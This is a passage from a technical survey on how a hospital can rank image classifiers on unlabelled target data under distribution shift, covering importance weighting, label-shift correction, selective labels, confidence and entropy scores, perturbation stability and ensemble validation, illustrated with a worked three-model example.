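Since OODSelect searches for failures, its results do not show how often a hospital would meet one by chance. A hospital that cares only about overall accuracy on a similar mix of patients can also ignore reversals within subgroups, unless its own patients come mainly from one of those subgroups or it must not do badly on any of them. The choice of metric also matters. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for such lines in tabular data, compares both accuracy and macro-F1 across the two domains, because accuracy may not be sensitive enough when a shift comes with class imbalance.

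### Why nearly equal source scores say little

A high $R^2$ partly reflects how different the candidates are. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the source scores on the probit scale, $b$ the slope of the line and $e$ the standard deviation of the scatter around it, then

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 s^2}{b^2 s^2 + e^2}.$$

Suppose that $R^2$ between source and target scores is 0.98 in a pool of models whose source scores vary widely. In another pool with the same fitted line and the same scatter, but a tenth of the spread in source scores, it is 0.33. If the scores and the scatter are roughly normal, the better of two randomly drawn models on the source is also better on the target 95% of the time in the wide pool, but only 69% of the time in the narrow one. Miller and colleagues' pools were wide because they included models trained on as little as 1% of the source data. A hospital is more likely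 to face a narrow pool, since bad models are rarely published. The underspecified models of D'Amour and colleagues are the limiting case, because their source scores are equal by design.

Sampling error makes this ranking even less reliable. Suppose two candidates disagree on 40 of 1,000 labelled source images, and exactly one of them is right each time. If one model is right on 23 of those images and the other on 17, the first leads by 0.6 percentage points. Forty tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 43% of the time, so this lead does not establish which model is better even on the source domain.

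The problem is worse when the score depends on a few rare cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways to stop models from using shortcuts, choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy over groups of images. In all but one of the datasets, the minority groups contained only two images each. The chosen models did much worse on test data than on validation data, and for the more complex shortcuts the validation score was sometimes a misleading guide to which hyperparameters were best. With two classes, a model that guesses at random gets both images in a group right one time in four, so a long search will probably find some models that do so by luck.

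### Weighting source images by their frequency in the target

If the hospital is willing to assume covariate shift, it can correct the source score. Each source image gets a weight equal to the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is how much more common such images are in the target than in the source. Because the relation between input and label is the same in both domains, the weighted average of the loss on source data equals the average loss on the target:

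$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,\ell(f(x), y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Neither density is known, but the hospital can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to distinguish target images from source images. If the two samples are the same size, an image that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The formula is exact, but estimates from it can be very unstable. Suppose one of 100 labelled source images shows an elderly patient, while 40% of target images do. The elderly patient's image then gets a weight of 0.40/0.01 = 40, and each of the others gets 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.61. Model D misreads ten younger patients' images but reads the elderly patient's correctly. Model E misreads two younger patients' images and the elderly patient's.

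| | Unweighted error | Weighted error | Weighted error if the two results on the elderly patient were exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

One image determines the ranking. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 6.1, so the 100 images carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. A hospital should compute this figure, which requires no labels, before it trusts a weighted score.

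*Importance-weighted cross-validation* uses the same weights to choose among training settings. The developer splits the source data into, say, five parts, trains on four, computes the weighted loss on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been held out once, and averages the losses. If the models are already trained, one weighted score per model on held-out source data is enough.

Whole images are a difficult basis for the weights. A classifier can often recognise a hospital from traces of its scanner, and then nearly all source images get weights close to zero. *Deep embedded validation*, the method proposed in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore computes the weights from each candidate's internal features. It also uses the fact that the true weights average exactly 1 over the source. Let $\bar L$ be the average weighted loss on the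 validation images and $\bar W$ the average weight. The score is

$$\bar L - b\,(\bar W - 1), \qquad b = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)}.$$

Suppose the 100 images had by chance included two elderly patients instead of one, and model E had misread both, along with two younger patients. Its weighted error would be 0.81. The average weight would be 1.39, which shows that elderly patients are over-represented in the sample. The correction would lower the score to 0.41, the right figure for a model that misreads every elderly patient and 2% of the others. But the hospital still couldn't tell whether E misreads every elderly patient or just happened to misread these two.

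Weights based on features also change the assumption. Images with similar features in a candidate's internal layers must now have the same chance of disease in both domains, which may hold for only some candidates. UDA creates a further difficulty because it trains a model to make the features of the two domains indistinguishable. When it succeeds, all the weights are close to 1 and the score is nearly the same as the source score. The same happens if the training has matched the wrong classes, for instance by giving diseased target images the features of healthy source images.

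*Reverse validation* uses source labels in a different way, without any density ratio:

1. Train a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the target images.
3. Train a second model in the opposite direction, with the pseudo-labelled target images as labelled data and the source images without their labels.
4. Test the second model on held-out source images, whose true labels are known.
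5. Prefer the training settings whose second model makes the fewest errors.

The method assumes that bad pseudo-labels will produce a bad second model. A collapsed model such as C labels every target image as healthy, so the second model learns to do the same and gets only half of the source images right. But errors in the two steps can cancel. If the first model matches diseased target images with healthy source images, and the second model repeats the mismatch when it labels the source images, the source labels come out right even though the target labels are all wrong. The method also doubles the training, and a hospital that has the finished models but not the algorithm that produced them cannot carry it out as described.

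Causal structure can also link the domains when the data are tables of medical variables. The developer assumes a causal graph or learns one from the source (for example, age affects disease and disease affects a blood marker), and assumes it also holds in the target. Each candidate's predictions fill the missing outcome column of the target table, and the developer chooses the candidate whose completed table fits the graph best. The graph alone is a weak constraint because it specifies only which variables depend on each other. Unless the developer also specifies whether each effect is positive or negative, swapping "diseased" and "healthy" throughout the column would leave the fit unchanged.

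### Correcting for a new class prior

Label shift needs only one weight per class, which is much easier to estimate than a weight for every image. If a model flags a share $m$ of the target images, and on the source it flags a share $t$ of the diseased images and $u$ of the healthy ones, the share of diseased target images is

$$\pi = \frac{m - u}{t - u}.$$

In the three-model example, this gives the 10% disease share already found from A's positive calls. For C it gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the hospital has to score C with the share estimated from A.

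With more than two classes, the hospital finds the new class priors $\pi_j$ by solving the equations $\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j = \mu_i$, one for each class $i$. Here $M_{ij}$ is the share of source images of class $j$ that the model assigns to class $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the share of target images that it assigns to class $i$. This method is called *black box shift estimation* (BBSE) because it uses only a model's outputs. If the model often confuses two of the classes, small sampling errors in $\mu$ cause large errors in the estimated priors of those classes.

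In the three-model example, the difference in class prior alone changes the accuracy ranking from A, B, C on the source to A, C, B on the target. The following table gives the ranking for every possible disease share.

| Share of diseased images | Order by accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | C, A, B |
| 4% to 29.6% | A, C, B |
| 29.6% to 77.5% | A, B, C |
| Above 77.5% | B, A, C |

The hospital therefore needs only a rough estimate. If its 1,000 images are a random sample and A's rates come from 500 diseased and 500 healthy source images, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A range from 7% to 13% lies well within the second row, so the ranking is settled under label shift. But if prevalence is below 4%, the collapsed model has the highest accuracy. Correcting the prior cannot fix this, because the problem is the choice of accuracy as the metric.

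*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) derives the error that a hospital makes by skipping the correction. If the disease share is $p$ on the source and $q$ on the target, source accuracy exceeds target accuracy by $(p - q)(t - v)$, where $v$ is the share of healthy images that the model clears. The difference is −0.067 for A, +0.111 for B and −0.400 for C. When disease is rarer on the target, source accuracy underrates cautious models and overrates those that flag freely. If $t - v$ were the same for all candidates, every score would be off by the same amount and the source ranking would still be correct.

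The researchers then tested selection with a corrected score. The candidates were classifiers of four types with many hyperparameter settings, and the researchers drew 1,000 small target samples per dataset with random class priors. For each sample, they estimated every candidate's accuracy using a more elaborate method related to BBSE, and chose the candidate with the highest estimate. Over the 29 datasets in their results, the chosen models had an average accuracy of 0.771, against 0.745 for models chosen by source validation. The corrected score did better on 15 datasets and worse on 12. On a credit dataset, it raised accuracy from 0.496 to 0.769. The accuracy of the models chosen by source validation on that dataset had a standard deviation of 0.291 over the samples, close to what one would expect from a collapsed model, which predicts only one class and so has an accuracy equal to that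 class's share of the sample. These tests favour the method because the researchers created the shift by resampling, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held.

### When only some source patients have labels

Held-out source data may misrepresent the source domain. Hospitals learn the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctor ordered it, and banks learn about repayment only from people who got a loan. This problem, called *selective labels*, can combine with covariate shift.

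Suppose half of the source patients look severely ill and half look mildly ill, and doctors tested 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among target patients, only 20% are severe. Model F is wrong on 30% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, while model G is wrong on 20% of both.

| Correction | Estimated error of F | Estimated error of G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Selective labels only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
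| Covariate shift only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The uncorrected score ranks G above F, and either correction alone gives a tie. With both corrections, the hospital finds that F is better for its own patients.

The estimator of Ulichney and Coston makes both corrections. It requires that, among source patients with the same recorded features, doctors' decisions to test were unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of a test. The estimator begins with a regression $\hat\mu(x)$, fitted on the tested source patients, which predicts the model's loss from a patient's features. Averaging $\hat\mu$ over the target patients gives a first estimate. A second term then corrects it with the prediction errors on source patients, whose actual losses $L_i$ are known:

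$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat\mu(x_j) + \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in \text{tested source}} \frac{\hat g(x_i)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\,\big(L_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\big).$$

$\hat g(x)$ is the estimated probability that a patient with features $x$ belongs to the target group, and $\hat\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability that the patient is a tested source patient. The ratio $\hat g(x)/\hat\pi(x)$ is large for patients who are common in the target but rare among those tested. The correction averages to about zero when the regression is accurate, and it removes the regression's error when the weights are accurate. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so if the weights are off by 20% and the predicted loss by 0.10, the bias is about 0.02.

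Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They kept the real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test, so that they would know the true error. In the simulation, older patients were at higher risk and less likely to be tested, and about 30% of source patients had a recorded outcome. Over 20 repetitions at each strength of selection, the combined estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. The estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the error at all three, and by more when testing depended more on patient features. The combined estimator's advantage in overall error was less clear, because an estimator with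 a single correction did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the intervals at the third were too wide to identify the best method.

The study also used real results of four laboratory tests. For a marker of cardiac stress, the uncorrected estimate and the one corrected only for selective labels were well below the combined estimate at two of the hospitals. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so this part of the study shows that the corrections change the estimates but not which estimate is right.

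The study evaluates one fixed model and does not rank several. But the method accepts any loss, so to compare two models, a hospital could enter the difference between their losses for each patient. Patients for whom both models make the same prediction would contribute zero, and the same weights would serve for both models. In the robustness tests, every estimator became more biased as the relation between features and outcome changed from source to target, so the combined estimator does not protect against concept shift.

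## Ranking by each model's own predictions

A hospital without source data can still run each candidate model on its own images and examine the predicted probabilities. A classifier usually computes one raw number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. For $n$ target images and $K$ classes, these probabilities form an $n \times K$ *prediction matrix* $P$, in which row $p_i$ holds the probabilities for image $i$. The largest entry in a row is the model's confidence in its prediction for that image.

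Some scores rank a model higher when its predictions are certain, so that each row has one large entry. Others rank it higher when its predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so that the columns have similar totals, and some combine both criteria. In the three-model example, suppose A gives its predicted label a probability of 0.93 on every image, while B gives 0.80 and C gives 0.99.

### Certainty

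*Mean confidence* is the average of each image's largest predicted probability, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j p_{ij}$. The intuition is that a model is less confident on images it handles badly, so the most confident model should be the most accurate. In the example, this ranks the models C, A, B, so the hospital selects C, the collapsed model, which misses every patient.

C's mean confidence is 0.09 above its accuracy and A's is 0.02 below. This difference of 0.11 is larger than A's 0.05 lead in accuracy, so mean confidence ranks C above A. Mean confidence ranks two models in the wrong order whenever the worse model is more overconfident than the better one by more than the accuracy gap between them.

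A model's confidence can also change while its predicted labels stay the same. Doubling all of B's logits would not change which logit is larger for any image, so B's accuracy would remain 0.65, but its confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, above A's.

*Temperature scaling* uses the same operation to improve calibration. It divides all logits by one constant, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data. In tests by Garg and colleagues on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, mean confidence missed the true accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average without temperature scaling and by 6.0 points with it. On satellite images, the error was still 12.8 points with temperature scaling, down from 33.5.

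*Mean entropy* uses the whole row instead of its largest entry. The entropy of one prediction is

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and $\ln K$ when it gives all classes the same probability. The hospital picks the model with the lowest average. With ten classes, a model that gives 0.6 to one class and 0.4 to another has an entropy of 0.67, while one that gives 0.6 to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has 1.55, although both have the same confidence. In the three-model example, there are only two classes and each model's confidence is constant, so mean entropy gives the same order as mean confidence and also picks C.

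Ranking models by mean entropy would match ranking them by log loss, a common penalty for wrong probabilities, if every model were strongly calibrated on the target domain. Strong calibration means that among images given the same class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Without this calibration, low entropy shows only that a model's predictions are confident. In one transfer from photographs to artworks, Musgrave and colleagues found that checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had roughly the same entropy score. The plain Spearman correlation between entropy score and accuracy was 0.845, but the weighted version was 0.247.

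### A confidence cut-off from the source

If labelled source data are available, the hospital can correct for each model's overconfidence. The simplest correction takes source accuracy and adds the change in mean confidence from source to target. This removes any bias that is the same in both domains. If A, B and C each have the same constant confidence on the source as on the target, the change is zero and the corrected scores equal the source accuracies, which put A first and C last.

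*Average thresholded confidence* makes a different correction, which doesn't need the bias to be constant:

1. Run the model on held-out source images and record its confidence on each.
2. Find the cut-off $t$ for which the share of source images with confidence above $t$ equals the model's source accuracy.
3. Run the model on the target images.
4. Take the share of target images with confidence above $t$ as the estimate of target accuracy.

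Suppose a model gets eight of ten source images right and its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.83, 0.70 and 0.60. Any cut-off between 0.70 and 0.83 leaves eight images above it. If the hospital uses 0.75 and 55% of the target images have a confidence above that, the model's estimated accuracy on the target images is 0.55. The estimate does not depend on which two source images the model got wrong.

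Each candidate has its own cut-off, which helps with ranking. Doubling the logits of a two-class model raises its confidences and its cut-off together, so the same images stay above the cut-off and the estimate doesn't change. The method also uses source accuracy, which helps against collapsed models. If C's confidence varied randomly and independently of the image, about half of the target images would lie above its cut-off and its estimate would be 0.50. That is far below its true accuracy of 0.90, but it would keep the hospital from choosing C. The method fails with the constant confidences of the example, because all of a model's predictions lie on the same side of any cut-off.

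The estimates order the models correctly if each cut-off remains valid on the target, or if the estimation errors are similar for all candidates. An artificial problem from Garg and colleagues shows how a cut-off can stay valid even when accuracy falls. In a version with concrete numbers, positive images have a reliable feature spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2, and a misleading feature that is either +1 or −1. Negative images have the same features with the signs reversed. The model adds the two features and labels the image positive if the sum is above zero. Its confidence grows as the sum gets further from zero.

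When the misleading feature is +1, the sum is at least 1.2 and the model is always right. When it is −1, the sum is spread evenly between −0.8 and 1.2, so the model is wrong on 40% of these images. If the feature is −1 in 10% of source images, source accuracy is 96%, and the cut-off must be at a distance of 0.4 from zero to leave 4% of images below it. If the feature is −1 in half of the target images, accuracy and the share of images beyond the cut-off both fall to 80%. Half of the errors lie beyond the cut-off, so it doesn't identify them, but the two shares still match because an equal number of correct images lie within it.

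They stop cancelling if the reliable feature on the target ranges only from 0.2 to 1.2. With half of the images misleading, the model's true accuracy is then 60%, but its estimated accuracy is 70%. Another model with a true accuracy of 65% and an accurate estimate would rank below it. The size and type of the shift can matter more than the method's average performance. When Deng and colleagues tested rankings of 65 models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.992 on a fresh collection of CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.220 on the original photographs with severe noise.

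### Margins and neighbourhoods

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) explains why certainty should be related to accuracy. It assumes *low-density separation*, meaning that the best boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. The absolute value of a logit is proportional to the distance between an image's internal representation and the boundary of that class. If many target images lie close to a boundary, the boundary probably cuts through a group of similar images, and the model must then get some of them wrong. The assumption comes from work in which labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. Under a shift, Xie and colleagues must also assume that the errors in the logits are moderate and don't drastically change the order of the classes.

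Their score, MaNo, is

$$\left(\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_{ij}^{4}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the normalised logit of image $i$ for class $j$. The fourth power gives most of the weight to large entries. Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as a generalised form of average entropy rises, so it rewards certainty. It also ignores which column an entry is in. A model that labels all images "healthy" with 0.99 confidence gets the same score as one that labels half of them "diseased" with that confidence. With the usual softmax probabilities as $q_{ij}$, MaNo picks C.

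Unlike the other methods, MaNo can replace the softmax. Exponentiation magnifies errors in the logits, so MaNo substitutes $1 + z + z^2/2$ for $e^z$ unless the model's predictions are, on average, very far from uniform. Xie and colleagues found that the polynomial worked and the softmax failed on a collection of images where a network was badly calibrated, but that the softmax worked better on another collection where the network was well calibrated. With the cut-off that Deng and colleagues use, a two-class model keeps the softmax only if its confidence is typically above 0.9999, so MaNo would use the polynomial for A, B and C.

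The polynomial is smallest at $z = -1$ and rises again below that, so a logit of −4 counts as much as a logit of 2. Adding a constant to both logits also changes the score, and can change which model the hospital chooses, even though every probability stays the same. If each model's two logits are equally far above and below zero, MaNo scores A, B and C at 0.717, 0.656 and 0.686, so A ranks first. If the lower logit is always zero, the scores are 0.735, 0.649 and 0.792, and C ranks first.

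In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose a score for a case in which entropy fails. They generated source data as two clouds of points, one per class, and made the target data by moving one cloud. They trained one network on the source data alone and a second to also align the two domains. The second network matched many target points with the wrong class but was very confident about them, so it had lower entropy and ranked higher by that measure. While aligning the domains, it had separated points that were originally close together.

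Their *soft neighbourhood density* measures whether target points keep their neighbours. It treats each image's softmax output as a vector, scales the vectors to length 1, and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair as their inner product. For each image $i$, it turns the similarities to all other images into weights that add up to 1, and then averages the entropy of these weights over the images:

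$$W_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\ln W_{ij}.$$

Saito and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05, so a neighbour whose similarity is 0.3 lower than another's gets about 1/400 of the other's weight. High entropy is good here because it means an image has many neighbours that are almost equally close. The score orders models correctly if target images that lie close together belong to the same class and a better model places them closer together.

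A collapsed model gets the highest possible score, because all images are then equally close neighbours. C scores $\ln 999 = 6.91$, against 6.56 for A and 6.22 for B. Whenever a model's outputs are nearly identical within each predicted class, the score is approximately $\ln n$ minus the entropy of the predicted class shares, so the model with the most uneven shares scores highest. Saito and colleagues warn about identical outputs and advise checking that the model has a low loss on source training data. C would fail that check, but a hospital without source data can't run it. In the benchmark of Musgrave and colleagues, this score consistently did worse than all the others.

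### Spread over the classes

Scores that reward spread are meant to catch collapse. Deng and colleagues note that under a shift, a model often predicts a few classes too frequently and neglects the rest. *Marginal entropy* detects this from the average prediction $\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_j \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j.$$

A's average probability of disease is $0.11 \times 0.93 + 0.89 \times 0.07 = 0.165$. B's is 0.458 and C's is 0.010. The entropies of these averages are 0.447, 0.690 and 0.056 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). C ranks last, as intended, but B ranks first, so the hospital chooses B and has a regret of 0.30, the largest possible in this pool.

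Marginal entropy fails here because it assumes that the classes are about equally common. Only 10% of the images show disease, so a perfect and fully certain model would have a marginal entropy of 0.325, less than either A or B. Marginal entropy can rank models correctly if the classes are balanced and the worse models are worse because they neglect some classes. Even then, it favours uncertain models, since one that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image would have the maximum of 0.693. Marginal entropy also failed on the blood cells that Sharma and Tapadiva studied.

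A hospital that knows the approximate class prior can compare the predictions with that prior instead of an even split, an adaptation that Deng and colleagues suggest. Suppose the hospital estimates a disease share of 10% under the label shift assumption, as before. Models A, B and C classify 11%, 43% and 0% of images as diseased, so they differ from the estimate by 1, 33 and 10 percentage points. This ranks them A, C, B, which is the correct order by accuracy. But a model that labelled 100 random images as diseased would match the prior exactly, and its expected accuracy would be only 0.82.

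### Certainty and spread together

*InfoMax* subtracts mean entropy from marginal entropy:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

This is the mutual information between the image and the predicted label, which measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about what the model will predict. A model scores high if each prediction is certain but different images get different labels. For C the two terms are equal, so its score is 0. The model that always answers 0.5 also scores 0.

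A scores 0.194 and B scores 0.189, so InfoMax picks A, the best model, but only by a small margin. If B's confidence were 0.82 instead of 0.80, its score would be 0.218 and the hospital would choose B, even though B's predicted labels would be the same. Labelling 43% of the images as diseased raises B's score a lot, and its low confidence only just offsets this. Two assumptions fail here, because the classes are far from balanced and the models are not equally overconfident.

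If all candidates were calibrated in the strong sense described above, each model's average prediction would equal the true class prior. All candidates would have the same marginal entropy, so InfoMax would give the same ranking as mean entropy. Marginal entropy therefore affects the ranking only when some candidates are miscalibrated. It helps if the miscalibrated models predict too few classes, as C does, but hurts if they spread their predictions too widely, as B does.

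The *nuclear norm* of the prediction matrix also combines the two properties. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far its rows extend in independent directions. Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}}.$$

With two classes, the squared nuclear norm is the sum of all squared entries of $P$ plus $2\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The sum grows with certainty, and $2\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is zero when all rows are identical, as they are for a collapsed model. A, B and C score 0.839, 0.798 and 0.700, so the hospital again chooses A. An overconfident B would overtake A once its confidence exceeded about 0.84, so this ranking is less fragile than InfoMax's but can still fail.

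Uneven classes also lower the nuclear norm less than they lower InfoMax. If a model is fully certain and assigns $n_k$ images to class $k$, its nuclear norm is the sum of the square roots of the $n_k$. A perfect model in the example would get $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{900} = 40$, or 89% of the maximum, compared with 47% of the maximum on InfoMax. Deng and colleagues say the nuclear norm does not rely on class priors, but it is still highest for an even split. Their results on the wildlife photographs, where the classes are very uneven, are consistent with a reduced sensitivity to imbalance. The Spearman correlation with model performance was 0.876 for the nuclear norm and −0.190 for InfoMax.

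They also tested the effect of imbalance directly, by making some classes rarer in corrupted ImageNet photographs. They used one model across many test sets, so the results are weak evidence about ranking models. Mean confidence tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance, and marginal entropy tracked it poorly throughout. InfoMax and the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. This ratio is 0.11 in the three-model example.

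| Score | A | B | C | Model chosen | Regret in accuracy | Regret in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.990 | C | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| Mean entropy (lowest wins) | 0.254 | 0.500 | 0.056 | C | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| MaNo with softmax | 0.782 | 0.673 | 0.832 | C | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 6.56 | 6.22 | 6.91 | C | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| Marginal entropy | 0.447 | 0.690 | 0.056 | B | 0.30 | 0.122 |
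| InfoMax | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.839 | 0.798 | 0.700 | A | 0 | 0 |

Some UDA algorithms train models to optimise the same scores that developers later use to rank them, by minimising entropy or by maximising InfoMax or the nuclear norm. A model trained this way can score well even if its accuracy hasn't improved. The score can still be useful, though. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, choosing by the nuclear norm from a pool of models trained to maximise it gave an average accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 66.0% for choosing by source accuracy and 71.1% for the oracle choice.

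### Stability under perturbation

Another way to check whether target images lie close to a model's boundaries is to disturb the images slightly and count how many predictions change. Talks and colleagues use this to rank segmentation models, which label every pixel, for example as nucleus or background. They disturb either the input, mostly with random noise, or the model's internal features, by setting some to zero at random (*dropout*). The disturbance doesn't need to resemble the shift between the domains, because it only has to push pixels towards the boundaries.

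For one image and one class, let $I$ be the set of pixels that the model assigns to the class before the perturbation, after it, or both. With $\hat y_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for the prediction at pixel $i$ before and after, the consistency is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_i \neq \hat y_i].$$

The score averages this over the classes and any repeated perturbations, then takes the median over the images so that a few odd images have little influence. Suppose a model marks 400 pixels as nucleus before the perturbation and 380 after it, with 360 in common. Then $I$ has 420 pixels, 60 of which have flipped, and the consistency is 0.857. The method leaves out pixels that are background both times because, over all the pixels of a one-megapixel image, the consistency would be 0.99994 and almost any model would look stable.

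A second version weights each unchanged pixel by the geometric mean of the model's two probabilities for it. The ranking then depends on confidence again, so it has the calibration problem again.

Talks and colleagues tested both versions on microscope images, with four target datasets for mitochondria and four for nuclei. The table below gives each score's average Spearman correlation with the models' F1 on the target.

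| Score | Mitochondria (15 models) | Nuclei (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pixels, input noise | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Flipped pixels, dropout | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Weighted by confidence, input noise | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Weighted by confidence, dropout | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The nuclear norm did well when Talks and colleagues turned one of the mitochondria datasets into a classification task, where models only had to tell whether a patch contained a mitochondrion. Its failure therefore comes from segmentation rather than microscopy itself. Talks and colleagues suspect that scores developed for classification assume compact, well-separated classes, which the usual segmentation losses don't enforce. Class imbalance may also contribute, since most pixels are background.

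Some tasks require the model to separate individual cells. The numbers that it gives to the cells are arbitrary, so counting flipped labels makes no sense. The method instead checks whether pairs of pixels that belong to the same cell in one prediction also do so in the other. Let $w_{kl}$ be the share of pixels that belong to cell $k$ after the perturbation and cell $l$ before it, and let $\tilde s_k$ and $\hat s_l$ be the shares of the individual cells. The consistency is

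$$\frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \tilde s_k^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l \hat s_l^2}.$$

If a perturbation merges two neighbouring cells of equal size into one, no pixel changes between cell and background, but the consistency score falls to 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. When the perturbation was input noise, this score had an average Spearman correlation with performance of 0.83 for both cells and nuclei. An earlier method, which compares the centres of objects across an ensemble of models, reached 0.16 for cells and 0.53 for nuclei.

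In the ToothFairy2 challenge, models label 42 structures in three-dimensional scans of the jaw, and the test scans come from an institution that did not supply the training data. Talks and colleagues ranked eight models, including two of the top entries. With input noise, the Spearman correlation with overall performance was 0.96 for flipped pixels and 0.86 for the version weighted by confidence. On the maxillary sinuses, the weighted version reached only 0.50. Talks and colleagues think poor calibration on the test scans explains the weighted version's weaker results. The nuclear norm and two other scores had no statistically significant correlation with overall performance.

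One perturbation per image was enough, so each model has to process the images only twice. The method also works with models that return only labels. A perturbation that is too weak makes all models look stable, and one that is too strong makes even good models look unstable, but Talks and colleagues found a broad range of strengths that worked.

Stability is evidence of accuracy only if a model's predictions depend on the relevant content of the image. No perturbation changes C's answer, so its consistency is perfect. Talks and colleagues observed the same problem in some of their weakest models, which marked everything as foreground or everything as background and got very high scores. (If a model marks everything as background both times, $I$ is empty and the formula is undefined, so the user must decide how to treat that case.) They suggest also comparing the candidates' predictions with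 each other, which could reveal a model that is stable because it has collapsed.

A model can also respond to the image and still be consistently wrong. VNC, one of the mitochondria datasets, contains other structures that look like mitochondria. Talks and colleagues adapted models to it with Mean Teacher, a UDA method that trains a model to give consistent predictions under perturbation, and a few of the adapted models reliably marked the wrong structures. The Spearman correlation was 0.24 on VNC, against 0.81 to 0.91 on the other three datasets. With a simpler UDA method that doesn't train for consistency, it was 0.47 on VNC. Mean Teacher had reinforced the confusion between mitochondria and the similar structures, and because it trains for the consistency that the score measures, the mistaken models looked stable.

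## Ranking by agreement among the candidates

Several methods compare each candidate's predictions with those of other models. This may expose a model that looks good when the hospital examines it alone but consistently marks the wrong structure, because the other candidates probably don't all make the same mistake. These methods need no target labels, and some need no source data either, but most depend on which models are in the pool and how much their errors overlap.

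### The model closest to the average

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, propose *ensemble validation* (EnsV):

1. For each target image, average the class probabilities from all the candidates. This average is the prediction of the *ensemble*.
2. Take the class with the highest average probability as a pseudo-label.
3. Compute each candidate's accuracy against the pseudo-labels and choose the candidate with the highest.

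In the three-model example, A and B both flag 110 images and only B flags another 320, so the majority vote matches A's labels. Averaging the probabilities gives the same labels. With the earlier confidences (0.93 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.99 for C), the average probability of disease is 0.58 on the 110 images and 0.29 on the 320. A agrees with the ensemble on every image, C on 89% and B on 68%, so EnsV ranks the models A, C, B, which is their correct order by accuracy.

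With only two candidates and two classes, the average always predicts the same class as whichever model is more confident about the image. If the pool contained only A and B, the ensemble's prediction would match A's, but it would match B's if B's confidence were 0.95 instead of 0.80. EnsV then has the same weakness as mean confidence. Hu and colleagues identify three difficult cases, which are a pool of one good and one poor model, a pool of nearly equal candidates, and a pool of mostly poor ones.

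They also tested the last of these by starting with the most accurate of 28 models from one UDA method and adding the others from best to worst. Both the ensemble and the model that EnsV chose stayed above the pool's median accuracy throughout.

### What the proof covers

Let $p_i$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to the true label of an image. Its log loss is $-\ln p_i$, and the ensemble's is minus the logarithm of the average probability. Because $-\ln$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

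$$-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\Big) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(-\ln p_i\big).$$

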